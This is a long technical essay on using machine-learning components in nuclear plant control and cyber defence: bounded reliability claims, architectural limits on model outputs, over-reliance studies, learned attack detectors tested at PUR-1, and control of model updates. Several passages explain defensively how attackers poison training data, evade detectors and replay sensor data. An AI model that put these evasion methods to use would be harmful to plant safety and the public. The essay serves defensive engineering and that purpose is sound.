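The highest safety class contains equipment that must act to prevent a serious accident, such as the protection system. Some engineers would keep learned components out of this class. They argue that if engineers can state exactly when the reactor must shut down, they can write simple software to do it, and that otherwise they have no way to show that a learned component will do it. Adelard thinks an AI component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software, and calls the limits on specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest uses. Attackers can also target a learned component's training data and pipeline. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advised against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels.

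Those who would admit learned components with bounded claims reply that a component can be partly specified. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified were trained to imitate a large table of correct answers. Engineers wanted the networks because they took up far less memory than the table, and could compare them with it. Conventional software can also fail because its requirements were wrong, and tracing the code back to those requirements does not reveal the error.

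Excluding such a component also has drawbacks. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. A machine that took over the work might occasionally damage the container, but the workers would receive less radiation. An operator making a bounded claim asserts only what it can support. It might claim that the component fails less than once in ten demands, which would take about 30 tests without a failure to support, and rely on other equipment for the remaining protection.

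The first group has two good answers. One is that if other equipment provides nearly all the protection, the learned component has not really entered the highest class. The other is that people tend to rely on a component more than a modest claim justifies. Staff who have seen a model give the right answer for two years may stop checking it, although the assurance case still depends on their checks. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person "in the loop" to take responsibility for errors that the person cannot easily detect. A bounded claim also covers only chance failures, so the operator cannot multiply the claimed failure rate by another system's if an attacker could reach both.

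Excluding learned components from reactor shutdown seems right for now. The task needs four comparisons and a vote, so a learned component would add uncertainty and ways to attack the system for very little benefit. But exclusion is a poor general rule for safety work. For inspecting welds or diagnosing worn equipment, there may be no conventional program that does the job as well, and someone can often check the answer before anyone acts on it. In such cases, an operator should be free to make a bounded claim about the component's reliability, provided that the operator states the conditions under which it holds, excludes deliberate attacks from the failure rate, and withdraws the claim when the weights change.

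The setpoint model falls between these cases. Its proposals can affect the plant within minutes, and nobody has tested it against enough real disturbances to estimate a useful failure rate. The operator therefore claims no reliability for it and must ensure that even its worst proposal cannot do serious harm.

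## Limiting what a learned component can do to the plant

The operator of the example plant cannot show that the setpoint model is reliable, but it can arrange the plant so that a wrong or malicious target does little damage. Engineers then assume that the model could produce any output, and analyse the equipment around it, which they can specify. Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that the safety claim in this kind of design can rest on traditional systems instead of the AI.

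### Five ways to limit the damage

The main options, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Option | What stops a wrong output | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person decides whether to act on it | The person believes it |
| One-way data supply | The model has no connection for sending commands | Staff enter the wrong value by hand |
| Fixed limits on commands | The controller rejects values outside a set range | A value inside the range is unsafe in unusual conditions |
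| Takeover controller | A simple controller replaces the model before the plant reaches an unsafe state | Both rely on the same false reading |
| Independent protection system | Separate equipment shuts the reactor down | The attacker reaches that equipment too |

At first, the setpoint model only gives advice, and staff type its target into the feedwater controller. But if its server has a two-way link to the controller and only a software setting prevents it from sending commands, an intruder can change that setting. A one-way data feed to the server removes that possibility. If the operator moves the model to Level 3, beside the controller, both will be on the same side of the plant's one-way gateway, so the operator would need a second gateway between them.

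If the operator later lets the model send targets directly, the connection must carry inbound commands, but the controller can still reject targets outside a set range. Suppose it accepts only targets between 45% and 55% of the measuring range. The protection system shuts the reactor down at 20%, so the normal target of 50% leaves a margin of 30 percentage points. The lowest target the model can set, 45%, reduces the margin to 25 points. Without the limit, an attacker could set a target of 30% and reduce the margin to 10 points.

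The feedwater controller has to enforce the limit, because an attacker who controlled the model's server could remove a limit set on that server. Engineers can then use a plant simulator to test the permitted range without knowing how the model works. Their results apply whether or not the model has been poisoned, and remain valid when the supplier sends new weights.

Limiting each command may not be enough if their effects add up. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings led conventional flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had limited how far the software could move the tail surface in one activation, but the software could activate again after the pilots corrected the movement. The feedwater controller should also limit how often and how fast the target can change. Otherwise, a compromised model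 could keep switching the target between 45% and 55% and wear out the valves.

Limits on targets don't help if a model moves the valves itself, because the safe valve position changes with conditions. Bye describes a learned controller in the chemical industry that regulated the level in a tank where a conventional controller could not be used. For a nuclear plant, Bye would first want such a controller limited to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for its intended use.

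Engineers can also add a simple, verified controller as a backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the system, and if a monitor detects trouble, it switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

The main design problem is deciding when to switch. Suppose a wrong valve position can lower the water level by at most 0.2 percentage points a second, and the simple controller needs 40 seconds to take over and stop the fall. The level can drop up to 8 more points in that time. With 2 points allowed for measurement error, the monitor has to switch at 30% or above to avoid the automatic shutdown at 20%. The simple controller can be less efficient than the model, since it only has to keep the level safe. The monitor needs its own level sensor, because it would never switch if it read the same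 falsified signal as the model.

An independent protection system is the strongest option because it responds to the state of the plant, regardless of how the model went wrong. It should share no software or network with the model. Bye lists diversity, analog backup and formal methods as the traditional ways of making such systems dependable, but does not think these methods are ready for AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends entirely on a single layer.

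The example plant's protection system runs different software from the model and has no network connection. However, technicians calibrate its level sensors with the same laptop they use on the feedwater controller, so the protection system is less independent than it appears on a network drawing.

### What the cyber agencies ask of operators

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies ask operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used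 to make safety decisions" in these environments. For other uses, they ask operators to:

- send data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved;
- set thresholds for returning to systems without AI;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI system if it fails;
- log its inputs and outputs under an identity that nobody could confuse with a person or another machine;
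- obtain control from vendors over when AI features are on.

The guidance is voluntary and contains no pass-or-fail test. The agencies advise operators to move a system into production only after "sufficient testing", but they do not define "sufficient". They also let each operator set the thresholds for returning to conventional systems.

In a fictional example from the guidance, a company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The company also requires "reliable" detection and "rare" false alarms, but gives no number for either. The only risk it names is replacing equipment too early. It does not mention that the model could miss a failing generator, an error an attacker would probably prefer.

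The agencies ask operators to compare false alarms with real faults. The example plant has about two pump failures a year. If the pump-fault model wrongly flagged a healthy pump in 5% of its weekly assessments, planners would get about eight false warnings a year across the three pumps, or about four for every failure.

The agencies could have asked each operator to write down its own pass mark before testing began, since they could hardly set one for dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems alike. The example plant's operator might decide to stop using the pump ranking if hand measurements twice showed serious wear that the model had missed. Planners would then know when to stop relying on the model, and inspectors could check whether they had stopped.

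### Levels of autonomy

The NRC's scale of AI autonomy runs from no AI to operation without human intervention, and a system's place on it is a guide to how much scrutiny the system may need. The agency distinguishes autonomy from automation. A conventional protection system acts without human approval, but it is automatic rather than autonomous because engineers chose its limits and responses in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines both when the system acts and what it does.

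One level for a whole system can hide important differences between its tasks. Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities*, therefore propose a grid. One side has four tasks: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. The other has five levels from an existing NRC guide on control-room design:

1. Manual operation: people do everything.
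2. Shared operation: the machine does some tasks and people do others.
3. Operation by consent: the machine acts when people direct or approve it.
4. Operation by exception: the machine acts by itself except in specified situations, and people can intervene.
5. Autonomous operation: the machine acts by itself, and people monitor it and provide backup where possible.

The setpoint model would collect readings autonomously, because nobody selects them. Both the model and the staff would interpret the readings, and the staff can also look at the pumps themselves. Staff would make the final decision and enter the target by hand.

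Kim and colleagues illustrate the grid with a security robot that finds an unlocked cabinet, which may contain critical digital assets. At the lower levels, staff view the robot's pictures and decide what to do. At the highest level, the robot identifies what is in the cabinet and chooses a response. Even then, the only physical action it can take is to lock the cabinet. A machine can therefore have a lot of autonomy but little power to cause damage, and an assessment team should record the two separately.

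The researchers, who work at the NRC but were giving their personal views, think people should stay involved in safety-related decisions and actions for the foreseeable future. They consider operation by exception sufficient oversight, but it seems inadequate for fast processes. If a bad valve command can cause a shutdown within a minute, being allowed to intervene is of little use to an operator dealing with another alarm.

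They also propose managing the cybersecurity of autonomous equipment in four steps, which are to assess the new risks, update policies and supplier checks, add protections such as reducing the machine's autonomy, and monitor whether those protections work. The NRC is continuing its research on the subject. Its staff give lower staffing costs as a possible reason for using autonomous systems. Kim and colleagues warn that people tend to become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, which makes it harder for them to take over when it fails.

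### How well people catch wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
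|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a mistaken judgement because of the advice in only 29. Under time pressure, they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

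In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy in reading radiographs fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. It rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right.

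These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. But in the three studies with smaller effects, people made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas the mammogram readers had the suggestion while judging. That may explain part of the difference. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

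Control-room staff could therefore write down their own target before seeing the model's proposal, and investigate if the two differ greatly. Asking them how much they trust the model would be less useful. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

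It is unclear how far any of this applies to reactor crews. Earlier studies had found that more automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator and concluded that the pattern did not apply to such complex work. Other researchers replied that the experiment might have been too small to detect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that over-reliance appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. An operator should therefore test its own crews with deliberately wrong proposals.

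Bye suggests going further and mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert, which he calls a "wild idea". Airport security similarly inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans. At a nuclear plant, this would be safer in the simulator, where following bad advice by mistake can't affect the plant.

Average results are a poor guide to performance under deliberate attack. If the AI in the radiography study were right 90% of the time, readers would gain an average of about 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8 = 11.6 percentage points. But an attacker can make the model wrong whenever it matters, and can keep trying. If staff rejected 80% of unsafe proposals and each decision were independent, an attacker who made ten unsafe proposals would have a 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. In practice, staff might become suspicious after the first few, unless the attacker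 spread them over several months.

Most of these experiments also measure what people do with wrong advice, whereas the pump-fault model can cause harm by giving no warning. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, points out that people may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, even if the system could not have detected the problem. The hand measurements guard against this because technicians take them every four weeks, whether or not the model has flagged a pump.

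### When an attacker can reach both systems

Suppose the model now controls the feedwater directly and issues an unsafe command once every ten years on average. An independent protection system fails to respond to one in 10,000 demands. If both failures happen by chance, the expected rate of unstopped unsafe commands is:

0.1 per year × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000 per year

Now suppose the unsafe commands come from an attacker, at the same rate, and the attacker can also disable the protection system one time in a hundred:

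0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or 1 in 1,000 per year

The result is a hundred times worse, even though the protection system's equipment is just as reliable as before. The second calculation leaves out the protection system's random failures, which would add only about 1% to the total.

Making the equipment ten times more reliable would reduce the first figure to 1 in a million per year but barely change the second. To reduce the second, the operator has to make it harder for one attacker to reach both systems. Halving the chance that an attacker reaches both, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, would almost halve the risk.

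The shared path matters even if most unsafe commands are accidents. Suppose only one in ten comes from an attacker. Accidental commands would then add 0.09 × 0.0001 = 0.000009 per year to the risk, and attacks would add 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 92% of the total.

All these figures are invented and assume that every unsafe command would cause harm unless the protection system stopped it. The attack rate is the weakest assumption, because attackers choose when to act, and security engineers dispute whether such rates mean anything. The one-in-a-hundred figure is also hard to justify, and at the example plant the shared calibration laptop could make it much higher. The comparison is still useful because it shows what the operator should look for.

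The team should therefore list everything that the learned component and the protection system share, including suppliers, sensors, power supplies, maintenance tools and the people who update them. The kiosk that scans portable media is easy to forget. If it scans both the model's new weights and the protection system's software, an attacker who compromises the kiosk might be able to tamper with both.

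### Do the limits remove the benefit?

Operators usually install a learned model to do something that people or conventional software cannot, and limits on the model can reduce that benefit. If the model finds that a target of 42% would put the least strain on a worn pump, a lower limit of 45% rules out that setting. If a person has to approve every action, the operator saves little on staff. A takeover controller may also interrupt the model when the model is right, so the plant often runs on the simple system even though the operator paid for an advanced one.

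Limits differ in how much they interfere with the model. An independent protection system interferes least, since it does nothing until the plant approaches an unsafe state, and nuclear plants need one anyway. Fixed limits interfere more, but the model can still choose the best target within the range. Whatever the model's test record, the operator can widen the range if simulations show that the plant would stay safe even with the model choosing the worst value in the wider range.

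Having a person check maintenance advice barely reduces its value, because planners usually have days to consider it. Bye notes that maintenance allows more time than online control to analyse the implications, though maintenance mistakes can leave hidden faults in the plant.

The objection is strongest for small reactors in remote places, where operating with few or no staff may be the main reason for using autonomy. Requiring a person to approve every command could make such a plant uneconomic. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where the worst consequences are small enough, such as for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant underground in a remote area. For ordinary industrial plants, he expects some human oversight will still be necessary.

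For a remote reactor, the designers could give up human approval but keep physical limits on the equipment and add cooling that works without a command. This would cost more at the design stage and could make the plant less flexible. But the operator should not use a learned controller if it is only worthwhile when allowed to put the reactor into a state from which no other system can recover it.

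## Using learned models to detect attacks

Operators can also use learned models to detect attacks that have got past other protections. Ordinary intrusion detection looks for unusual connections or traffic on a network. It can miss an attacker who replaces a true water level with a believable false one, because the false messages can have the same size and timing as the real ones. Stuxnet similarly replayed recordings of normal operation to the monitoring system.

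A process detector instead checks whether the readings make physical sense. Suppose 500 kilograms of feedwater enter a steam generator every second and 480 kilograms of steam leave. After five minutes, the generator should hold 6,000 kilograms more water. If the level reading has not changed, at least one of the three readings is wrong. To hide the extra water, an attacker has to falsify the readings so that they agree with one another.

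### From normal data to an alarm

Developers usually train learned detectors only on data from normal operation, because hardly any recordings of real attacks on reactors exist. Some detectors forecast the next reading from recent ones. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers, then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. After training, the forecast or reconstructed readings should be close to the actual ones in normal operation and less accurate when the actual readings are inconsistent with one another.

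The developers then run the detector on normal data it was not trained on and set an alarm threshold above most of the errors. They can also calculate the threshold statistically. Suppose a model predicts 60% power, the sensor reads 61%, and the difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The test value is then (1 ÷ 0.5)² = 4. If the errors are normally distributed, this value exceeds 3.84 in 5% of checks when nothing is wrong. A detector set to a 5% false alarm rate would therefore use 3.84 as its threshold and raise an alarm in this example.

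An alarm shows only that something is unusual. To distinguish an attack from a fault, developers add rules about signals that must agree, such as a control rod's position and the signal that shows whether the rod is moving. Explanation methods can also suggest which sensor to check first.

### The experiments at PUR-1

Much of the published work that uses real reactor data comes from PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. It was the first US reactor licensed with fully digital instrumentation and control, and its operators can record more than 2,000 signals.

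The NRC commissioned a study there to prepare for regulating AI in nuclear plants, according to MeriTalk's *NRC Eyeing AI Tech to Detect Cyberattacks on Power Plants*. The study's final report is *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024). *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scenario and gives detailed results.

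In the scenario, someone presses the shutdown button but the reactor keeps running, because of either an attack or an ordinary fault. False readings may then make the reactor appear to have shut down. The researchers built this scenario from recordings of normal operation, switching the button's signal on every 20 seconds and replacing up to three neutron signals with values from real shutdowns. They also flooded the network, raising traffic from about 30 packets a second to 870 or 24,000. The combinations gave one normal and 13 abnormal states. The normal data covered 67 plant signals over about 200,000 seconds, plus a smaller set of 11 computer and network signals.

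The system used three classifiers, each a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The first classified plant signals as normal or abnormal, the second detected network flooding, and the third distinguished abnormal plant signals caused by false data from those with another cause. On attacks like those in the training data, the first classifier missed six of 1,252 abnormal 20-second windows, and the other two made no errors.

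The researchers then falsified two signals that they had not falsified in training. The first classifier now missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal windows. The third labeled every window as false data, so it caught every real case but also mislabeled all 5,981 windows that had another cause. An operator who relied on it would have treated each of those faults as an attack.

The first classifier's record of no false alarms in 37,560 normal windows is also weaker evidence than it looks. The windows were 20 seconds long and started one second apart, so neighbours shared 19 seconds of data, and only about 1,880 windows could be chosen without overlap. Even if those were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.16% on the false alarm rate.

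*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting network trained only on normal data from 33 reactor runs. The network used eight signals to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The simulated attacker falsified one, two or five signals to make the reactor appear to shut down while it stayed at high power. The detector raised an alarm if the network's average prediction error was too high over either five seconds or 60 seconds, so it could pick up both sudden and gradual changes.

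The model flagged about 80% of the seconds under attack. Most of the misses came at the start of an attack, before the false power reading began to fall. Once the reading was falling, the model detected every attack. It also wrongly flagged about 0.8% of normal seconds.

The rules for telling an attack from other events worked better when the attacker falsified only the neutron count. The count then disagreed with its own rate-of-change signal in every flagged second. When the attacker falsified both signals, the remaining rules found a contradiction in only about a quarter of the flagged seconds. The researchers treat two contradictions in a row as proof that the cause is not equipment failure. That seems too strong, since a broken rate sensor would also disagree with the count. They tested the rules on genuine shutdowns and rapid power changes but not on broken sensors.

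Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, simulated the opposite deception. The reactor shut down, but the attacker repeated 20 seconds of earlier full readings five times, so the reactor still seemed to be running. They trained the autoencoder on complete operating cycles and then on 20 shutdowns. It monitored nine signals, and the attacker replayed between one and six of them.

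The choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Alarm threshold | Normal data wrongly flagged | Correct results, one signal replayed | Correct results, six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 86% | 98% |

The replay lasted about 100 seconds in a record of about 800, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been correct about 88% of the time. At the highest threshold, the detector was no more accurate than that when the attacker replayed one signal. At the middle threshold, a further analysis correctly marked at least 95% of each replayed signal's duration, but a pattern emerged only after about ten seconds of the attack.

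The attacker in this experiment never altered the three signals that show whether each control rod is moving. Those signals also stayed accurate in the false-data experiment. Neither experiment therefore tested the detector against an attacker who controlled all of its inputs.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) combines the earlier detectors with physics models that run alongside the reactor. The twin also includes the statistical alarm described above, with an example false alarm setting of 5%. Its power predictions differed from the measurements by an average of 9.2% across a full operating cycle. The paper tests the twin's accuracy and speed but gives no new attack detection rates.

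### From a research reactor to a power station

PUR-1 produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat. A power station that generates 1,100 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,300 megawatts of heat, or 330,000 times as much. PUR-1 has no main coolant pumps, steam generators or turbine, and water circulates through its core by natural convection. Moving a control rod changes the neutron count in a fairly simple way. At a power station, fuel temperature, coolant flow and the demand for steam also affect power, so a detector has to learn many more normal combinations of these variables.

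PUR-1 also operates differently from a power reactor. Its runs last about an hour and a half, and its records contain many startups and shutdowns. A power reactor may run for more than a year at nearly constant power while its sensors drift and its pumps wear. Its records may contain plenty of data from full power but very little from the rare conditions in which false alarms are most likely.

PUR-1 is still useful because its data contain problems that simulators often leave out. *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity Using AIML* (2025), a presentation on the NRC study, lists irregularities in the data among the main challenges. The full set of recordings was missing about 1.8 million values, all from periods when the reactor was shut down. A careless developer could train a model that recognises a shutdown by these gaps.

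### Why a low false alarm rate can be too high

Attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the detector is accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has 100 detectors, each of which checks a different system once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. The plant suffers one attack every ten years, and the detectors have a 95% chance of catching it.

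False alarms: 100 × 525,600 checks a year × 0.001 = 52,560 a year

True alarms: 0.1 attacks a year × 0.95 = 0.095 a year

Staff would get a false alarm about every ten minutes, and only about one alarm in 550,000 would be real. They would soon stop investigating, and an attacker could then succeed despite setting off an alarm. For half the alarms to be real, each detector could raise at most about two false alarms per billion checks.

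The PUR-1 results fall well short of that. At a plant that ran all day, a detector that flagged 0.8% of normal seconds would flag about 690 of them, although many would belong to the same alarm. A 5% setting with one check a second would flag about 4,300.

Operators could reduce false alarms by responding only after three alarms in a row. This would cut the rate from one in a thousand checks to one in a billion if false alarms were independent, but the unusual condition that causes one often lasts until the next check. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the hypothetical plant would still get three in a row about 36 times a day.

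Separate evidence would help more, such as an unexpected login or a record that someone had just connected a laptop. Security staff could look for it before disturbing the control room. Umer and Jilani (2022), in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, name false alarms as one of the problems holding back the use of learned detectors, along with previously unseen attacks and the computing power required.

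### Attackers who know about the detector

These calculations assume that the attacker does not try to avoid detection. In 2020 Alessandro Erba and colleagues tested attackers who do try, using data from water-distribution systems. In one dataset, a learned detector's success rate fell from 68% to 12% when the attacker altered the readings from four of the 82 sensors to hide the attack. Some of the attackers did not know how the detector worked and trained their own model to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. This approach also worked against other types of detector.

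Adding physical rules to a learned detector helps, but an attacker can take the rules into account. In 2021, Yifan Jia and colleagues used two water testbeds to search for false readings that would get past both a learned detector and a set of physical rules. The readings they found cut the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average without breaking the rules. They also explored training detectors on such readings. This can improve resistance to the attacks used in training, but a new search may find different attacks.

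Physics-based detectors can also miss replayed data. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli that a common statistical detector can lose almost all ability to detect it. The replayed data was recorded from the same plant in the same steady condition, so it has the right relationships between signals and the right amount of noise.

Mo and Sinopoli proposed watermarking, in which the controller adds small, secret, random changes to its commands and the detector checks that the sensors respond to them. For example, the controller might move a feedwater valve very slightly in a pattern that changes every minute. If an attacker replayed yesterday's sensor recording, it would show the response to yesterday's pattern instead of the current one. But the extra movement makes control less precise, and an attacker who has taken over the controller may know the pattern. At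 a nuclear plant, the operator would also have to show that the movements were harmless.

### Learned or physics-based?

In *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit*, Patel, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2023) compared a physics-based detector with a learned one on a power-plant simulator. They falsified the steam generator's water level and feedwater flow, usually by about 10% or less. The physics-based detector used the balance of mass and energy, while the learned one was trained on examples of normal and abnormal operation. Both detected all nine attacks. The physics-based detector took 8 to 17 seconds, while the learned one took 7 to 61 seconds and was slower in seven cases.

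Neither of the first two methods gave a false alarm, but the test included only 70 seconds of normal operation, far too short to measure a false alarm rate. A third method, which looked for changes in signal noise, missed an attack that imitated the normal noise.

Patel and colleagues conclude that conservation laws are the most robust way to check for anomalies. A physical law applies even in conditions that no one has recorded, and engineers can explain why a check based on it raised an alarm. But the equations still need accurate details of the plant. In an example from Umer and Jilani, the supplier of a water tank specified an upper limit of 1,100 litres, but readings showed that the limit in practice was 900. A learned detector could learn the actual limit from the data.

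Physics-based checks should therefore be the first choice where engineers have a good equation, as they do for water entering and leaving a steam generator. Learned detectors make more sense for equipment that is hard to model, such as a worn pump. Using both on the same readings adds less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who controls all those readings may be able to pass both checks. Patel and colleagues suggest keeping a few analog sensors that an attacker cannot hack for the mass and energy checks.

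### Assessing the detector itself

A detector that protects a critical system from cyber attack meets one of the six criteria for a critical digital asset, as the one-way gateway does. It needs the same kind of inventory entry as any other learned component, and the operator has to protect its "normal" training data from poisoning.

The detector's location also matters. The PUR-1 detectors run on the outer business network. In one of the two papers led by Dahm, the attacker cannot reach the detector, and in the other the attacker knows nothing about it. If the example plant ran its detector on the office network, an intruder there could turn off the alarm. The operator should put a detector for the feedwater system beside the controller, with its own supply of sensor readings and no ability to send commands. If the detector could shut the plant down, an attacker could cause a shutdown by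 setting it off.

Assessors should credit the detector only for particular steps of an attack, and only if staff have time to act. Suppose an attack closes the feedwater valves and freezes the level readings, and staff need to press the manual shutdown button within two minutes. If they take 80 seconds to confirm the alarm and act, that leaves 40 seconds for the detector to raise it. With the detection times from Patel and colleagues, the physics-based detector would always have been fast enough, and the learned one would have been too slow in two of the nine cases.

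Neither process detector can find the attack in the weeks before that, when the attacker's changes are on the laptop or lying dormant in the protection system, because the readings are still true. The operator still needs the weekly comparison of the laptop's software with a trusted copy, and should not drop any other control because of a detector until that detector has been tested on unfamiliar attacks, on ordinary equipment faults and against someone who is trying to evade it.

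Even then, the credit depends on the detector having at least one reading that the attacker cannot change. At the example plant, an analog level gauge that technicians calibrate without the shared laptop would provide one.

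## Keeping the assessment valid and having it inspected

A single work order could change arrangements that the example plant's assessment relies on, such as measuring pump vibration by hand and checking the calibration laptop every week. The 2009 rule, 73.54, requires the operator to evaluate any modification to a critical digital asset (CDA) before making it. Under NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), inspectors also expect a security impact analysis when the environment around an asset changes, even if the asset itself does not.

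### One patch, from warning to installation

Suppose the maker of the feedwater controller announces a flaw that lets anyone who connects to the maintenance port change the controller's program without a password. The maker offers a patch, but the plant cannot take the controller out of service until it refuels in five months.

The operator first records the flaw in its corrective action program, which staff use to log problems and track repairs. The team then determines whether an attacker could use the flaw at this plant. The office network has no path to the controller, but technicians connect the calibration laptop to that port, so an attacker could use the flaw. Until the patch is installed, a second technician compares the controller's program with a trusted copy after every connection.

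Next, the team examines the patch. The supplier's notes show that it also adds a remote diagnostic service, which would give attackers something new to exploit. The operator asks for a version without it. Engineers install that version on a spare controller, confirm that the flaw is gone, and check that the valves still respond as quickly as before. They also find that the engineers' workstation needs new software to communicate with the patched controller, and this second change requires its own evaluation.

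During the refuelling outage, technicians scan the patch at the kiosk, save the old program and install the new one. They then update the trusted copy. If they forgot, the next comparison would flag the patch as tampering, and someone might respond by restoring the flawed program.

### Retraining a model

The duty to evaluate changes covers the model that proposes feedwater setpoints, which is a CDA, but does not formally cover the model that ranks pumps for repair. The operator should still evaluate changes to the ranking model, because its supplier sends new weights every three months and the reasons for leaving it off the critical list may stop being true.

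New weights are a change even if the program keeps the same version number. Several other changes leave the weights alone and still matter:

| Change | What the operator does first |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same inputs and use | Repeats the agreed tests and compares the new version with earlier ones |
| New warning threshold | Measures missed failures and false warnings again |
| New sensor, bearing type or impeller | Checks whether the old test results still apply to that pump |
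| New use, such as postponing safety-pump tests | Classifies the model again and repeats the assessment |

An overall score is not enough to compare two versions. Suppose the operator has records of 40 failures that neither version was trained on, and each version catches 36. The new version may have caught three failures that the old one missed and missed three that the old one caught. If those three newly missed failures all involve the same kind of bearing wear, the update has created a blind spot. The operator should withhold some of the 40 records from the supplier, who might otherwise tune each new version to the test.

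The operator can also run the new version alongside the old one for four weeks, with planners seeing only the old ranking. This is a good way to find software faults and excessive warnings, but it provides very little evidence about missed failures. The plant has about two pump failures a year, so the chance of even one during the trial is only about one in seven.

Comparing each version only with the previous one would also miss slow poisoning. For example, the operator of the simple program that warns when vibration exceeds 5 millimetres per second might accept any update that moves this threshold by less than 0.3. An attacker who raised it by 0.2 each time would pass every check, and after ten updates the threshold would be 7, a level at which a pump has already failed. The operator should therefore also compare each update with the first version it accepted.

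To return to an earlier version, the operator needs the old weights together with the code and software libraries that ran them. It should keep these offline and practise restoring them. Several versions are better than one, because an attacker may have tampered with the training data long before anyone noticed. The plant must also be able to operate without the model. For the pump ranking, this means returning to the old inspection schedule, which requires enough technicians who still know how to carry it out.

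### When the plant drifts away from the training data

A model can become less reliable without any update. If a replacement sensor reads slightly high, the inputs change, and software that looks for unfamiliar readings may detect it. If the plant fits a new type of bearing that fails at a lower vibration, the readings may look familiar even though the same reading now indicates a bearing closer to failure. Nobody can detect this from the inputs alone, so planners have to compare the model's predictions with what technicians find when they open the pumps, which may take months.

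When either problem appears, the operator should stop showing the ranking for the affected pump, measure it by hand more often, and collect new records before asking for retraining. Automatic retraining on recent data is risky because, if a pump is wearing slowly, its readings may lead the model to classify wear as normal. An attacker could cause the same error by altering the readings gradually.

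### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device companies that want to keep improving their models face a similar problem. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Under a comparable provision in the EU's AI Act, changes that a supplier specified in its original conformity assessment don't trigger a new one.

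The format would transfer well to nuclear plants, but its benefit would be different. An American operator does not normally need the NRC's permission to patch a CDA, so an advance plan would save little waiting time. It would save more for a learned component whose updates needed a licence amendment. For the pump ranking, the main advantage is that the operator would set the pass marks before seeing the results, when nobody is under pressure to accept a disappointing update.

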